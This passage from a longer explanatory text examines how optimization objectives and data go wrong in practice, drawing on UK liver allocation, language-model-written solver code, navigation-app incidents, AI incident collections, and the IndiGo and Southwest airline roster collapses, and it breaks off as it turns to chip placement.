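Predicted survival after a transplant is close to the five-year maximum of about 1,826 days for both groups, so the score can't reflect a young patient's extra decades. Almost all of the difference in score comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Older patients may in fact die sooner at the same level of severity, but Attia and colleagues warn that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions. A proxy that predicts poorly would be a separate fault, and correcting it would not make the score count the years beyond the fifth.

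Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely while still below the minimum severity for a transplant. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to score that high. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not favour either age group.

The gap in waiting times between younger and older patients also grew. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than those over 60, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* put the later gap at 156 days. Its headline is misleading because the gap, not the wait itself, had grown about fourfold. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, says that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant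 however ill they are.

The effect on cancer patients is harder to establish. They are on the same ranked list as other patients, but their survival estimates come from separate statistical models, so an error in either model can move livers from one group to the other. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues had already questioned the score's output and called for more transparency. In the NHS Blood and Transplant review, liver cancer patients made up about 18% of adults joining the non-emergency list, but only 4 of the 69 patients who had 11 or more offers. This may mean they seldom ranked first, or their clinicians accepted earlier offers.

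NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Attia and colleagues acknowledge that short-term deaths on the list fell and that death rates became equal across age groups, so younger patients' longer waits did not mean a higher risk of dying. The evidence in the official review is less clear. Between 6% and 12% of patients, depending on the year they joined the list, died or became too ill to stay on it within a year, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The scheme was designed to reduce deaths on the list and lengthen survival, and it has had some success with at least the first. The dispute is mainly about whether survival beyond five years and equal waiting times should count too.

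NHS Blood and Transplant updated the survival estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the calculation for patients without cancer. Neither change extended the five-year horizon, and the October 2025 review announced no replacement for the score. The scheme already uses a constraint to protect patients with "variant syndromes", because the score doesn't apply to them. A random 10% of the livers that reach the non-emergency stage go to these patients first. A similar reserve could protect younger patients, though it would lower the five-year total somewhat.

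### When a language model writes the objective

People can now describe a planning problem in ordinary language and have a language model write the objective, the constraints and the code for a *solver*, the program that searches for the optimal plan. The model can leave out a requirement that was in the request.

Suppose someone asks for the shortest three-stop bus route on which no child rides for more than 25 minutes, and the generated code leaves out the limit. The solver returns A, B, C, which takes 33 minutes, and proves that no order is shorter. The proof is correct, but the child at stop A rides for 29 minutes. Correct code would have returned C, B, A, which takes 38 minutes, so the wrong plan looks better because it is shorter. If the limit had been 30 minutes, both versions would have returned A, B, C, and comparing their answers would not have revealed the missing constraint.

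In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the visible kind of error occurs. They gave 561 expert-checked tasks to 11 language models, whose accuracy ranged from 37% to 91%. The solver reported an optimal solution for 4,602 of the 6,171 resulting programs, but 338 of those solutions (7%) had the wrong objective value. In all, 1,907 programs failed, and about one in six of those appeared to have succeeded.

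The true share of faulty programs may be higher, because a program can reach the right answer from a wrong model of the problem. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a logic solver to look for plans that satisfied a language model's written mathematics but not its code, or the reverse. For 343 of 4,931 correct answers, the check did not confirm that the mathematics and the code described the same problem. The answers came from Qwen2.5 models, which are several generations old, so this share is weak evidence about current systems. Even with newer models, the check can't detect when the mathematics and the code both omit something the client asked for.

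The worst figures come from harder problems and older models. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs ran and produced a feasible solution, but only 0.5% were correct formulations. It also reports that between 15% and 54% of the reference answers in common benchmarks are wrong, which makes many published error rates unreliable. Missing constraints recur across this research. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025), which scored each part of a model separately, found that success depended mainly on complete and accurate constraints.

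*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) introduces tests that need no reference answer. Each test changes a number in the problem and checks whether the solution responds as it must. For example, a ride limit of zero should make the bus problem impossible, but the faulty code would still return a 33-minute route. The tests raised no false alarms on correct models and caught 56% of the main types of formulation error, as well as 40% of the errors that left the optimal value unchanged. They can't detect a missing constraint that makes no difference at any of the numbers tried. They also rely on the wording of the request, so they can't catch the omission of something the client forgot to mention.

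In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects. The models received the clients' original files and could question a simulated client, which supplied facts about the business but no modelling advice. Depending on the model, 45% to 88% of deliveries met every requirement in a hidden check, and those deliveries scored on average 97% to 101% of the original expert's solution. The models could therefore find good plans when they formulated the problem correctly, although each average covers only the tasks that the model got right. Wrong or missing fixed constraints made up 43% of Claude Opus 5's errors. For Grok 4.6, which met the requirements most often, 69% of errors concerned the objective or the handling of uncertainty.

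The models asked between 87% and 98% of their questions before writing any solver code. Between 11% and 37% of those early questions led to a confirmed fix, depending on the model. The few later questions often had a higher success rate, reaching 71% for one model when it already had a complete plan that was failing its own checks. The comparison is biased towards late questions, because by then the model often has a specific problem to ask about, but it fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's case for revising an objective after seeing what it produces.

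## Missing data: what navigation incidents show

An objective can cover everything a user wants and still lead to a dangerous plan if the program's data are wrong. For example, minimizing travel time is a sensible objective for most trips, but navigation software can only estimate travel time from what its map records about each road.

Suppose a driver asks a navigation program for the fastest route across a desert to a town. The highway takes 60 minutes. A 40-kilometre track also leads there, but the map does not record its surface. If the program assumes an ordinary rural speed of 80 kilometres an hour, it calculates that the track takes 30 minutes and returns that route. If the surface is loose sand and the car can manage only 20 kilometres an hour, the drive takes two hours, and a low car may get stuck. If the map had recorded the surface, the program would have returned the highway.

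Errors in the other direction usually do less harm. If the map makes a good road look slow, the program avoids it and the driver loses a few minutes. Similarly, the program in Louisville lacked a count of actual riders, so it planned for children who never boarded. These errors can do more harm when many people need the road. In September 2026, Google Maps showed Scotland's A9, a main road, as closed when it was open. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the app sent drivers down a single-track country road and that people in three Perthshire villages could not get out of their homes.

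Errors that make bad roads look fast are far more common in the routes a search returns than in the map itself. Suppose 2% of possible routes contain such an error, and each of these looks faster than any correctly scored route. A driver who picked one of 20 routes at random would get a bad one 2% of the time. A program that returns the fastest-looking of the 20 gets a bad one whenever the set contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With 50 routes, the probability rises to 64%. The risk is lower with real maps, because most gaps don't make a road look fastest, but the example shows how a more thorough search of the same map can be more dangerous.

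A missing bridge height causes a different problem, because height is a constraint. Without it, the program can't check whether a truck fits under the bridge, so its designers have to decide in advance what to assume. If they treat bridges of unknown height as passable, some trucks will hit them, but treating them as impassable rules out many safe roads and makes most trips longer.

### The 158 incidents

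Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, studied 158 news reports, each about a different serious incident involving navigation software. They had first asked police departments and national agencies in the United States and Germany, and found no official record of such incidents. So they used news reports, as public health researchers have done to study rare events such as murder-suicides. They searched a news database for English-language articles from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant ones. Two researchers read them all, removed opinion columns and kept the more detailed article when two described the same incident.

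Two coders with degrees in both computer science and geography drew up categories from 10 articles, then separately coded the same 40 to check their agreement. Their Cohen's kappa for the technological cause was 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. They then split the remaining articles between them. They left the cause blank when an article gave too little information, so only 120 incidents have a coded cause.

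| Technological cause | Incidents | Share of the 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect road attributes | 64 | 53% |
| Poor instructions or display | 18 | 15% |
| Unclear or wrong route preference | 18 | 15% |
| Confusion between places with similar names | 8 | 7% |
| Wrong coordinates for an address or place | 7 | 6% |
| Missing or incorrect roads and other objects | 5 | 4% |

An attribute is a fact about a road other than its position. Bad attributes were involved in 64 of the 158 incidents (41%). If the 38 incidents without a code had all involved bad attributes, the share would be 65%. In 30 of the 64, the problem was the road's physical character, such as its width or surface, and in 17 it was the clearance height. The remaining 17 included missing traffic rules and ferry lines that the map showed as roads. *Towards Better Driver Safety* (2020), which builds on this work, lists dangerous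 recommended routes as the cause of 47 incidents, the sum of the physical-character and clearance-height groups.

Map makers were adding roads faster than they could record details such as surface and clearance. Lin and colleagues suggested leaving a road out of the network until those two details are known, and taking the vehicle and the weather into account. Bad data on these details caused the most problems for trucks, since a road that is safe for a car may be too narrow for a truck or have too little clearance.

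In the 18 incidents with poor instructions, the route itself was often sound. One man was driving at night when his device told him to turn right where a freeway ramp ran beside a railway. He turned onto the tracks, and ten kilometres later he jumped out before a train destroyed the car.

Another 18 incidents involved route preferences. A Canadian couple in Nevada chose the "shortest" route, which used a little-maintained road. They were stuck for 49 days, during which the husband died. Better data about the road might not have changed the route, because a road's surface doesn't affect its length. The shortest distance was the wrong objective for the trip, and the couple needed a warning before they chose it.

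The reports describe 52 deaths, including those of two children, in 44 or 45 fatal incidents (the paper gives both numbers). But 21 of the fatal incidents involved distraction. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. That could have happened on a good route, so the 52 deaths can't all be blamed on bad plans.

The types of crash give some indirect evidence that routes mattered. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and overhead bridges made up 42% of the crashes in the news reports, but less than 2% of those in a representative sample of American police records. One would expect this difference if programs sent vehicles down roads that were too narrow or had too little overhead clearance. However, a truck wedged under a bridge is also more newsworthy than a rear-end collision, so the news reports may overrepresent such crashes.

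Among incidents where the coders could tell whether the driver was local, 78% involved drivers from outside the area. This fits the idea that local drivers already know what the map is missing. It doesn't measure how much riskier an unfamiliar area is, because the coders couldn't tell in 37% of cases and people probably use navigation more when they are away from home.

### Later deaths and the question of liability

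These reports are now about a decade old, and 97% came from five English-speaking countries. Later evidence is mostly individual cases, several involving broken bridges. In the earlier reports, temporary blockages accounted for only 3 of the 64 attribute failures.

In September 2022, Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, after driving off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. Schoenbaum (2023) reported that his family sued Google for negligence, alleging that he had been following Google Maps. According to Fortune (2023), the court filing includes a resident's report of the collapse, sent to Google in September 2020, and a November 2020 email in which Google confirmed it was reviewing the change. If the allegation is true, Google was also too slow to correct its map, since it had nearly two years to act on the report. The family also sued the owners of the land. The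 highway patrol said vandals had removed the barriers, according to Straight Arrow's *Family sues Google over man’s death after he followed Maps’ directions*.

In November 2024, three men on their way to a wedding died in Uttar Pradesh, India, when their car fell from an unfinished bridge. The BBC's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps* reported that floods had destroyed part of the bridge earlier that year. Local people avoided it, but the men were from elsewhere, and there were no barricades or signs. Police believed the men had been following Google Maps. ETV Bharat reported that Google removed the route four days after the deaths.

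Ashish Nair, a former Google Maps employee, told the BBC that the company gets millions of complaints a day and prioritizes those about heavy traffic or from the authorities. A complaint about a broken bridge on a quiet road could therefore go unaddressed for a long time. The app also tracks users' movements, but a lack of cars doesn't by itself show whether a road is broken or just quiet.

Other deaths had less to do with missing data. In February 2025, the OECD's *Fatal GPS Misdirection in Rio's Favelas* recorded several fatal shootings in Rio de Janeiro after navigation apps led drivers into areas controlled by drug gangs. A program that minimizes travel time would choose the same streets even if its map marked every gang's territory, unless its objective or constraints accounted for the danger.

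Navigation apps still send drivers onto dirt roads. In November 2023, Google Maps directed people driving home from Las Vegas onto a track in the Mojave Desert, and Google apologized. Pujol (2026) reports in *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* that an Arizona sheriff issued a new warning about the app in the summer of 2026.

Neither the Hickory case nor the one in Uttar Pradesh appears to have produced a court ruling on Google's liability. In India, police opened a case against four road engineers. Deccan Herald reported that it also covered an unnamed Google Maps official, while India Weekly reported that the official was under investigation but not yet part of the formal complaint. Lawyers there disagree about whether a map provider can be liable. One of them, Saima Khan, told the BBC that Indian law protects platforms that merely pass on other people's information,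 but that a provider might be negligent if it had correct, timely information and failed to fix its map. The Paxson family alleges this kind of negligence under American law.

### The map or the driver

Lin and colleagues coded what the technology did wrong. They give a figure for distraction but not for drivers who missed a sign or drove into visible water, so their 53% doesn't measure how many of the drivers it covers could have stopped in time.

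The two shares would not add up to 100% anyway, because sometimes either repair is enough on its own, as with the roadworks on the three-stop bus route. Suppose better data would have prevented 60 crashes out of 100, careful driving would have prevented 70, and every crash was preventable by at least one of these. Then 30 could have been prevented either way.

News reports can't supply these numbers. Reporters seldom see the route the device displayed, and the driver either died or has a reason to blame the device. In a case at Belapur, near Mumbai, Google said its internal review found that Maps did not recommend the route in question, according to Deccan Chronicle. Outsiders can't check whether it did without the company's records. To settle such a case, an investigator would need the destination the driver entered, the route on the screen, the map data from that day, and evidence of what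 the driver could see.

At the bridge in Uttar Pradesh, it is hard to blame the driver because there was no barrier or sign. The evidence is weaker in the case of two doctors in Kerala who died in 2023 after driving into a river. Police said they had been following an app, and warned people not to rely too much on one when roads are flooded. Drivers can sometimes see a flood that the map doesn't show, but may trust the route anyway. That would be a form of automation bias, which is hard to measure from news reports.

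### What incident collections can show

Several organizations collect reports of harm involving AI. Volunteers and staff at the AI Incident Database gather news articles about each incident, and editors review them. The database held 1,505 records on 17 June 2026, and a similar collection, the AIAAIC repository, held 2,249, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026).

The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on the events tagged with concepts such as machine learning or self-driving cars. Language models then identify which events are incidents, where an AI system led to harm, and which are hazards, where it plausibly could. The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles.

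These collections can show that a type of failure happens and suggest how. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a collapsed bridge can stay on a map for years after someone reports the collapse. But *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) points out that nobody can calculate the probability of an incident from these collections, because the number of systems in use is unknown and many incidents go unreported.

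Navigation has better usage figures than most software, but they still don't show how often it causes harm. The BBC reported about 50 million Google Maps searches a day in India, or roughly 18 billion a year. It also mentioned three fatal cases there between 2021 and 2024, in which six people died. That works out to about one death per 12 billion searches, but this rate means very little because the three cases were examples, not a full count, and most searches are not for unfamiliar roads in bad weather. An estimate of the app's overall effect would also have to include the people it saved from getting lost, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

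The choice of collection also affects how many incidents are found. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. All of these collections depend heavily on what journalists choose to report. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that 61% were misuse and 27% were unreliable outputs. It suggests that bias and gradual loss of accuracy rarely appeared because companies don't disclose such internal failures. A roster that slowly exhausts its crews would probably be missing from these collections for the same reason.

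News coverage could also distort the share of fatal accidents in Lin and colleagues' study, though the direction is unclear. Journalists prefer to cover fatal accidents, but when a driver dies alone, there may be no evidence that navigation software played a part.

Harm from plan-only optimizers may also go unrecorded in AI incident collections because people disagree about whether these systems are AI. Under the OECD's definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, including recommendations, for some objective. A route search arguably fits, but someone who reserves the term for systems that learn from data would exclude it. The OECD monitor's entry on Rio gives machine-written reasons for listing the case, and one describes navigation apps as "assumed to involve AI". The AI Incident Database also lists the bridge deaths in Uttar Pradesh, where an app "allegedly"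 directed the car (AI Incident Database's *Report 4367*). But a report of a bad bus timetable may never get an AI tag, particularly if the vendor denies using AI, as AlphaRoute did. A low count of harmful timetables in these collections is therefore not evidence that timetables are safe.

### Coding incidents by human or machine cause

The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database by cause. The model records whether a human, an AI system or something else was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The share of incidents attributed to humans has risen every year since 2021, according to the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*.

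This doesn't mean that users are becoming more careless. The initiative also classified 51% of incidents as intentional, and the systems involved were most often used to make deepfake videos. Many of the humans responsible are committing fraud, which is very different from following a bad route.

The coding seems fairly consistent. In a pilot with 10 incidents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with the agreed judgements of two experts. On cause, every model matched those judgements more often than the experts had initially matched each other. On severity, the experts agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.31. But the experts and the models all used the same news reports, so their agreement can't show whether the reports were right. The same is true of the 0.79 in the navigation study.

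*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) coded 202 privacy and ethics incidents from the AIAAIC repository and traced many of them to poor organizational decisions and failures to comply with the law. It also warns that causes inside organizations are underrepresented because developers and users of AI seldom disclose them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found the same lack of detail in 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Since the database began tagging official responses, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. In aviation, by contrast, specialist teams investigate accidents and publish their findings, and the audit of Louisville's bus plan came closer to that practice.

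## Plans with too little slack: airline crew rosters

Airlines leave better records of bad plans than most users of optimization software do, because regulators investigate when an airline strands many passengers. In December 2025, IndiGo, India's largest airline, cancelled thousands of flights after new rest rules for pilots exposed how little spare time its rosters had. Southwest Airlines had a similar collapse in the United States in December 2022, although it said it had enough crews and aircraft. It couldn't match them up again after a storm scattered them.

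### Why optimal plans have little room for error

Suppose a program minimizes the total wages in a roster and can adjust each crew's hours by small amounts. If every constraint had room to spare, the program could cut a few more hours and lower the cost. An optimal roster of this kind therefore has at least one constraint with no room left, and usually many. Plans made of indivisible parts can keep a little room by accident. For example, the bus route A, B, C had a minute to spare only because no order of stops could use it.

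A plan with no slack is risky because its figures are estimates. If a constraint has no slack and the true figure is as likely to be worse than the estimate as better, the plan breaks that constraint half the time. With ten such constraints and independent errors, the chance of meeting all ten is 1 in 1,024.

In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) examined PILOT4, a standard test problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires one quantity to exceed another by at least 23.4. In the optimal plan the two quantities are about 104,958 and 104,935, so the constraint only just holds. The second quantity depends on coefficients such as 8.598819. These look like measurements, and few measurements are accurate to more than three or four digits. Errors of up to 0.1% in these coefficients can raise the second quantity by 105, about 4.5 times the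 required margin. In their 1,000 trials with random errors of this size, the plan broke the constraint half the time.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, had already studied 90 problems from the same collection. In 13 of them, errors of 0.01% made the optimal plan break some constraint by more than 50%. Most were less fragile, but a planner can't tell from the score which kind they have.

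### Buying protection

*Robust optimization* picks the plan with the best guaranteed score among those that satisfy every constraint for all values of the data within a stated range. In the 90 test problems, protection against errors of 0.1% worsened the score by less than 1%. An older approach, stochastic optimization, lets a plan break its constraints with some small probability. Its plans can score better, but the planner has to know how likely each error is, and Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that planners seldom do.

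Protecting against the worst value of every figure at once can be wasteful. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim devised a way to limit this protection. The planner chooses a number Γ, and the plan must still work if any Γ of the n uncertain figures in a constraint take their worst values together. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of breaking the constraint is at most exp(−Γ²/2n).

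Suppose a pilot makes 64 short flights a month under a cap on flying hours, and each flight may run up to 10 minutes over or under its planned time. To guarantee that the pilot never exceeds the cap, the roster must leave 640 minutes free. With Γ = 24, it leaves 240 minutes free, and the pilot exceeds the cap in at most 1.1% of months. The smaller margin works because some flights run short while others run long, so it stops working if bad weather makes all of them late.

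### How many reserves are enough?

Suppose an airline has 1,000 crew duties a day, and each person has a 3% chance of being absent, independently of the others. On average, 30 people are absent each day. The airline can keep reserves, who are paid to be available and fly only if someone is absent.

| Reserves | Days with too few | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 165 |
| 35 | 15% | 56 |
| 40 | 3% | 11 |
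| 45 | 0.35% | 1 |

An airline that keeps one reserve for each expected absence is still short on nearly half of all days. With ten more, it has enough on about 97% of days. Each further reserve is needed less often. A 41st would fly on only 3% of days, so hiring one saves money only if an uncovered duty costs more than about 33 times a reserve's daily wage. It may well cost that much, since an uncovered duty can ground a full aircraft. However, if the objective counts only wages and the plan assumes that everyone turns up, the optimal number of reserves is zero, as was the optimal number of follow-up calls for the clinic.

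Now suppose a new rule cuts the time that each person may work by 10%. If everyone was already working up to the old limit, the same staff can cover only 900 of the 1,000 duties. Even on a day without absences, nobody is left to fly the other 100, and 40 reserves are too few to cover them. Independent absences partly cancel out across a large staff, but a rule affects everyone at once. If the roster had used only 90% of the permitted time, the same staff could still have covered every duty under the new rule.

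Unlike sickness, a new rule comes with a date, so an airline can hire people or cut flights before it takes effect.

### IndiGo's collapse in December 2025

In early 2024, India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, announced new rules on pilots' duty and rest, according to The Wire (2026). They were to take effect in two phases, in July and November 2025. The second phase, which was mainly about night flying, extends the official night by an hour, to 6 a.m., allows a pilot only two landings during the night, and limits many duties to 10 hours (Sam, 2026, *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027*). India's civil aviation minister, Kinjarapu Rammohan Naidu, told parliament that the airline IndiGo had promised full compliance and confirmed that it was ready for its winter schedule (*Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*).

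IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 between 3 and 5 December, stranding more than 300,000 passengers, according to The Tribune's *DGCA slaps Rs 22-cr fine on IndiGo over December flight disruptions* (2026). The airline operated only 706 flights on 5 December but recovered to more than 1,800 a day within about a week. Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test* reports about 4,500 cancellations from 1 to 9 December, affecting more than a million passengers.

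A four-member committee that investigated for the regulator blamed "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the rules, "deficiencies in system software support" and weaknesses in management. ANI's *DGCA imposes Rs 22.20 crore penalty on IndiGo* (2026) adds that IndiGo had designed its rosters to maximize duty periods, with minimal margins for recovery. The rosters relied increasingly on swapping aircraft between flights and on *deadheading*, in which crew travel as passengers to reach their next flight. If the flight carrying a deadheading crew is late, the flight they are due to operate is late too, so delays spread much as they did between runs on Louisville's buses.

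### Software or management?

The committee's full report is confidential, according to *DGCA committee files report on IndiGo chaos* (Tripathi, 2025). The published summary doesn't identify the software or explain what was wrong with it. "Deficiencies in system software support" could mean that the rostering program encoded the new rules incorrectly, that it was too slow to build new rosters once flights were failing, or that it gave managers no warning of how thin the margins were, and each of these would cause harm through a different channel. The state broadcaster's report, *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (News On AIR, 2026), doesn't list software among the causes.

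There is more public evidence about management. The committee found an "overriding focus on maximising utilisation of crew, aircraft and network resources", which describes an objective that was management's job to choose. The regulator warned the chief operating officer for failing to assess how the winter schedule and the new rules would affect operations. It also cautioned the chief executive and ordered IndiGo to remove the head of its operations control centre from that role. One of the six violations it penalized was a failure to balance commercial aims against crew fatigue.

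Even a perfect rostering program would have produced rosters with little slack if IndiGo had set it to maximize utilization with no minimum reserve. So the choice of objective was probably a larger cause than the software, although nobody has published an estimate of how much each contributed. Better software might have shown managers the problem in time to cut flights.

It is also unclear whether IndiGo had enough pilots. Tripathi reports that a separate review found the airline had 891 more pilots in November than global standards require, which suggests that scheduling was at fault. But India's airlines say the new rules could increase the number of pilots they need by about 25%, so IndiGo could have exceeded the global standard and still had too few pilots under Indian rules. Business Today's *Inside IndiGo's FY26 hiring gap* (2026) reports that the airline added 18,000 flights that financial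 year but only 330 pilots.

Wolters Kluwer points out that a rival, SpiceJet, added 100 flights for stranded passengers under the same rules. This is weak evidence that an airline could avoid such a collapse under those rules, because SpiceJet is much smaller and may have had idle aircraft.

### The fine and the relaxed rules

The regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, made up of 18 million for the six violations and 3 million a day for breaking the new duty rules from 5 December to 10 February. The airline also had to pledge a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the regulator releases in stages as it verifies reforms to management, crew planning, software and board oversight.

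Critics thought the fine was too small. The aviation consultant Mark D Martin put it at about $2.2 million and said IndiGo had been "let off the hook easily" (Outlook Business, 2026). The fine comes to roughly 89,000 rupees for each flight cancelled on the three worst days, while Air India reportedly charged close to 60,000 rupees for a single Delhi–Mumbai ticket during the crisis. A planner who counted only the fine as the cost of a cancellation would have little reason to pay for more reserves.

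Naidu told parliament that IndiGo had already refunded more than 7.5 billion rupees, over 30 times the fine. The airline also gave affected passengers travel vouchers worth 10,000 rupees each. Its chief executive, Pieter Elbers, left after the disruption, according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026). But IndiGo kept its customers, and its share of the domestic market reached a record 66.3% by June 2026.

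The government ordered IndiGo to add reserve crew. It also cut the airline's winter schedule by 10%, according to *DGCA Panel Submits Confidential Report On IndiGo Crisis* (Gajara, 2025). In the example with 1,000 duties, a 10% cut would exactly match the lost working time. The regulator also exempted IndiGo from some of the new rules until 10 February 2026. The pilots' association objected that the regulator had agreed in November not to grant exemptions for commercial reasons.

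Relaxing a rest rule creates spare crew time without hiring anyone, but it puts the risk on tired pilots and their passengers. In October 2026, the regulator postponed full compliance for all airlines for the third time, to 31 March 2027. Until then, pilots may make three night landings instead of two in certain periods, if they then rest for twice as long as they worked. The airlines cite the cost of fuel and extra crew, and IndiGo's managing director argues that the rules reduce pilots' productivity (Free Press Journal, *IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules*). Pilots' groups say the delays let airlines put off hiring. The regulator says it will allow no easing after March (Hindustan Times, *No easing of pilot duty rules from March*, 2026).

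### Southwest, where the repair failed

Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers over Christmas 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). A winter storm set off the cancellations, but more than 13,000 of them came between 24 and 29 December, after it had passed. In Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?*, executives said they had enough staff and aircraft for the holiday schedule.

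Southwest repaired its schedule with two programs. The Baker rerouted aircraft and passengers, and SkySolver reassigned crews. In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Casey Murray (2023) testified for the pilots' union that the Baker took little account of crews, so its repairs could require pilots who weren't available.

Suppose an airline has one aircraft left for two flights, one with 150 passengers that needs four hours of crew time and one with 120 that needs two. The only available crew can legally work for three more hours. A program that plans only for aircraft and passengers keeps the fuller flight and cancels the other. The crew program then has nobody to assign to the remaining flight, so all 270 passengers are stranded. A program that planned aircraft and crew together would have kept the flight with 120 passengers.

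The storm was worse than Southwest expected, and the airline had to cancel many flights at the last minute. Andrew Watterson, its chief operating officer, explained that SkySolver was good at changing future schedules but couldn't record changes that had already happened. Once SkySolver fell behind, its data no longer matched where the crews were, and it couldn't assign them properly. Karnofsky's tool would have the same weakness because its data is fixed.

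Schedulers then had to track crews by hand. Pilots waited for hours on the phone to report where they were, and some had no hotel, which delayed the rest they needed before flying again. On 26 December, Southwest cut more than half its flights for several days to reset the network. By Murray's count, between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers during the crisis, and the airline flew 517 aircraft empty to get them back into position. Nearly all the cancelled flights had a captain and first officer when Southwest cancelled them.

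Murray's union negotiates with Southwest over contracts, and the testimony is harsh about management. But Watterson described the same problem when he told staff that the company's technology could not match available crews with available aircraft. Bob Jordan, the chief executive, said the technology "got overwhelmed" but did not cause the collapse. His claim has some merit because, according to Murray, other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble. The gap in the software therefore did serious damage only in combination with Southwest's own processes and its many late cancellations. Some of those cancellations happened because the airline had too little de-icing equipment, a shortage Watterson admits in The Spokesman-Review's *‘We messed up’ in holiday travel meltdown* (2023).

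The government imposed a $140 million penalty on the airline for slow refunds, missing notifications and poor customer service. It separately investigated whether the schedule had been unrealistic, but closed that inquiry without making a finding. The airline put its losses from the collapse at about $800 million.

### What slack and repair cost

In the test problems, protecting a plan against tiny errors in the data made it less than 1% worse. Airlines face much larger disturbances, and protection against those costs more. In the reserve example, covering ordinary absences on 97% of days takes 40 extra people, or 4% of the staff. Covering a sudden 10% cut in working time would take at least another 100, most of whom would usually have nothing to do. When a change is announced long in advance, adjusting the schedule in time is cheaper.

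A plan that can be repaired needs less slack. Suppose the same 1,000 duties are spread evenly over ten bases, with four reserves at each, so the total is still 40. If reserves can't move between bases, at least one base is short on 87% of days. Covering every base on 97% of days would take eight reserves at each, or 80 in all. An airline that can find its reserves and fly them to where they are needed can manage with fewer than 80, though probably not as few as 40, because moving them takes time. At Southwest, thousands of available pilots were of little use while the airline couldn't track them.

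The company behind SkySolver patched the program so that it could record past changes. Southwest also spent $112.4 million on its network control centre, including programs that plan the recovery of aircraft and crews, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025). Among the ten largest US carriers, Southwest rose from sixth in punctuality and eighth in completed flights in 2022 to third in both in the first nine months of 2025. The department credited the investment and waived the last $11 million of the fine. But the ranking is weak evidence that the recovery programs work, because Southwest spent more than $1 billion on its operations as a whole, and a good average over nine months doesn't show how the programs would cope with another storm like the one in 2022.

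## Cheap scores in place of real results: chip placement

An airline can put wages and working hours into its objective because it knows both before anyone flies. Chip designers want a fast, small chip that uses little power, but a placement program can't measure a layout's final speed, size and power use while it searches, so it scores a proxy instead. AlphaRoute's objective omitted shorter rides, whereas a chip proxy is supposed to represent the results the designers want, so the harm depends on how well the proxy predicts those results.

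### What a placement program decides

A chip design starts as a list of components and the connections between them. *Macros* are large blocks such as memories, and a circuit may have a handful or more than a thousand. *Standard cells* are small logic gates, and a circuit often has hundreds of thousands or millions. A *net* connects two or more components. Macro placement fixes the position of every macro on the silicon, and the cells and wires then have to fit around the macros.

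Other programs then place the standard cells, build the *clock tree* (the wiring that synchronizes the components) and route the remaining wires, first roughly in *global routing* and then exactly in *detailed routing*. Only then can designers calculate the final timing. *Slack* is the time a signal has to spare before its deadline in each clock cycle, and it is negative when the signal is late. *Worst negative slack* measures how late the latest signal is, and *total negative slack* is the sum for all late signals.

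In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) found that running one layout through detailed routing took an average of 3.7 hours across ten freely available circuits. In *BBOPlace-Bench*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave each search method they compared up to 10,000 tries per chip. At 3.7 hours a try, a search that used all 10,000 tries would take more than four years on a single machine.

### Half-perimeter wirelength

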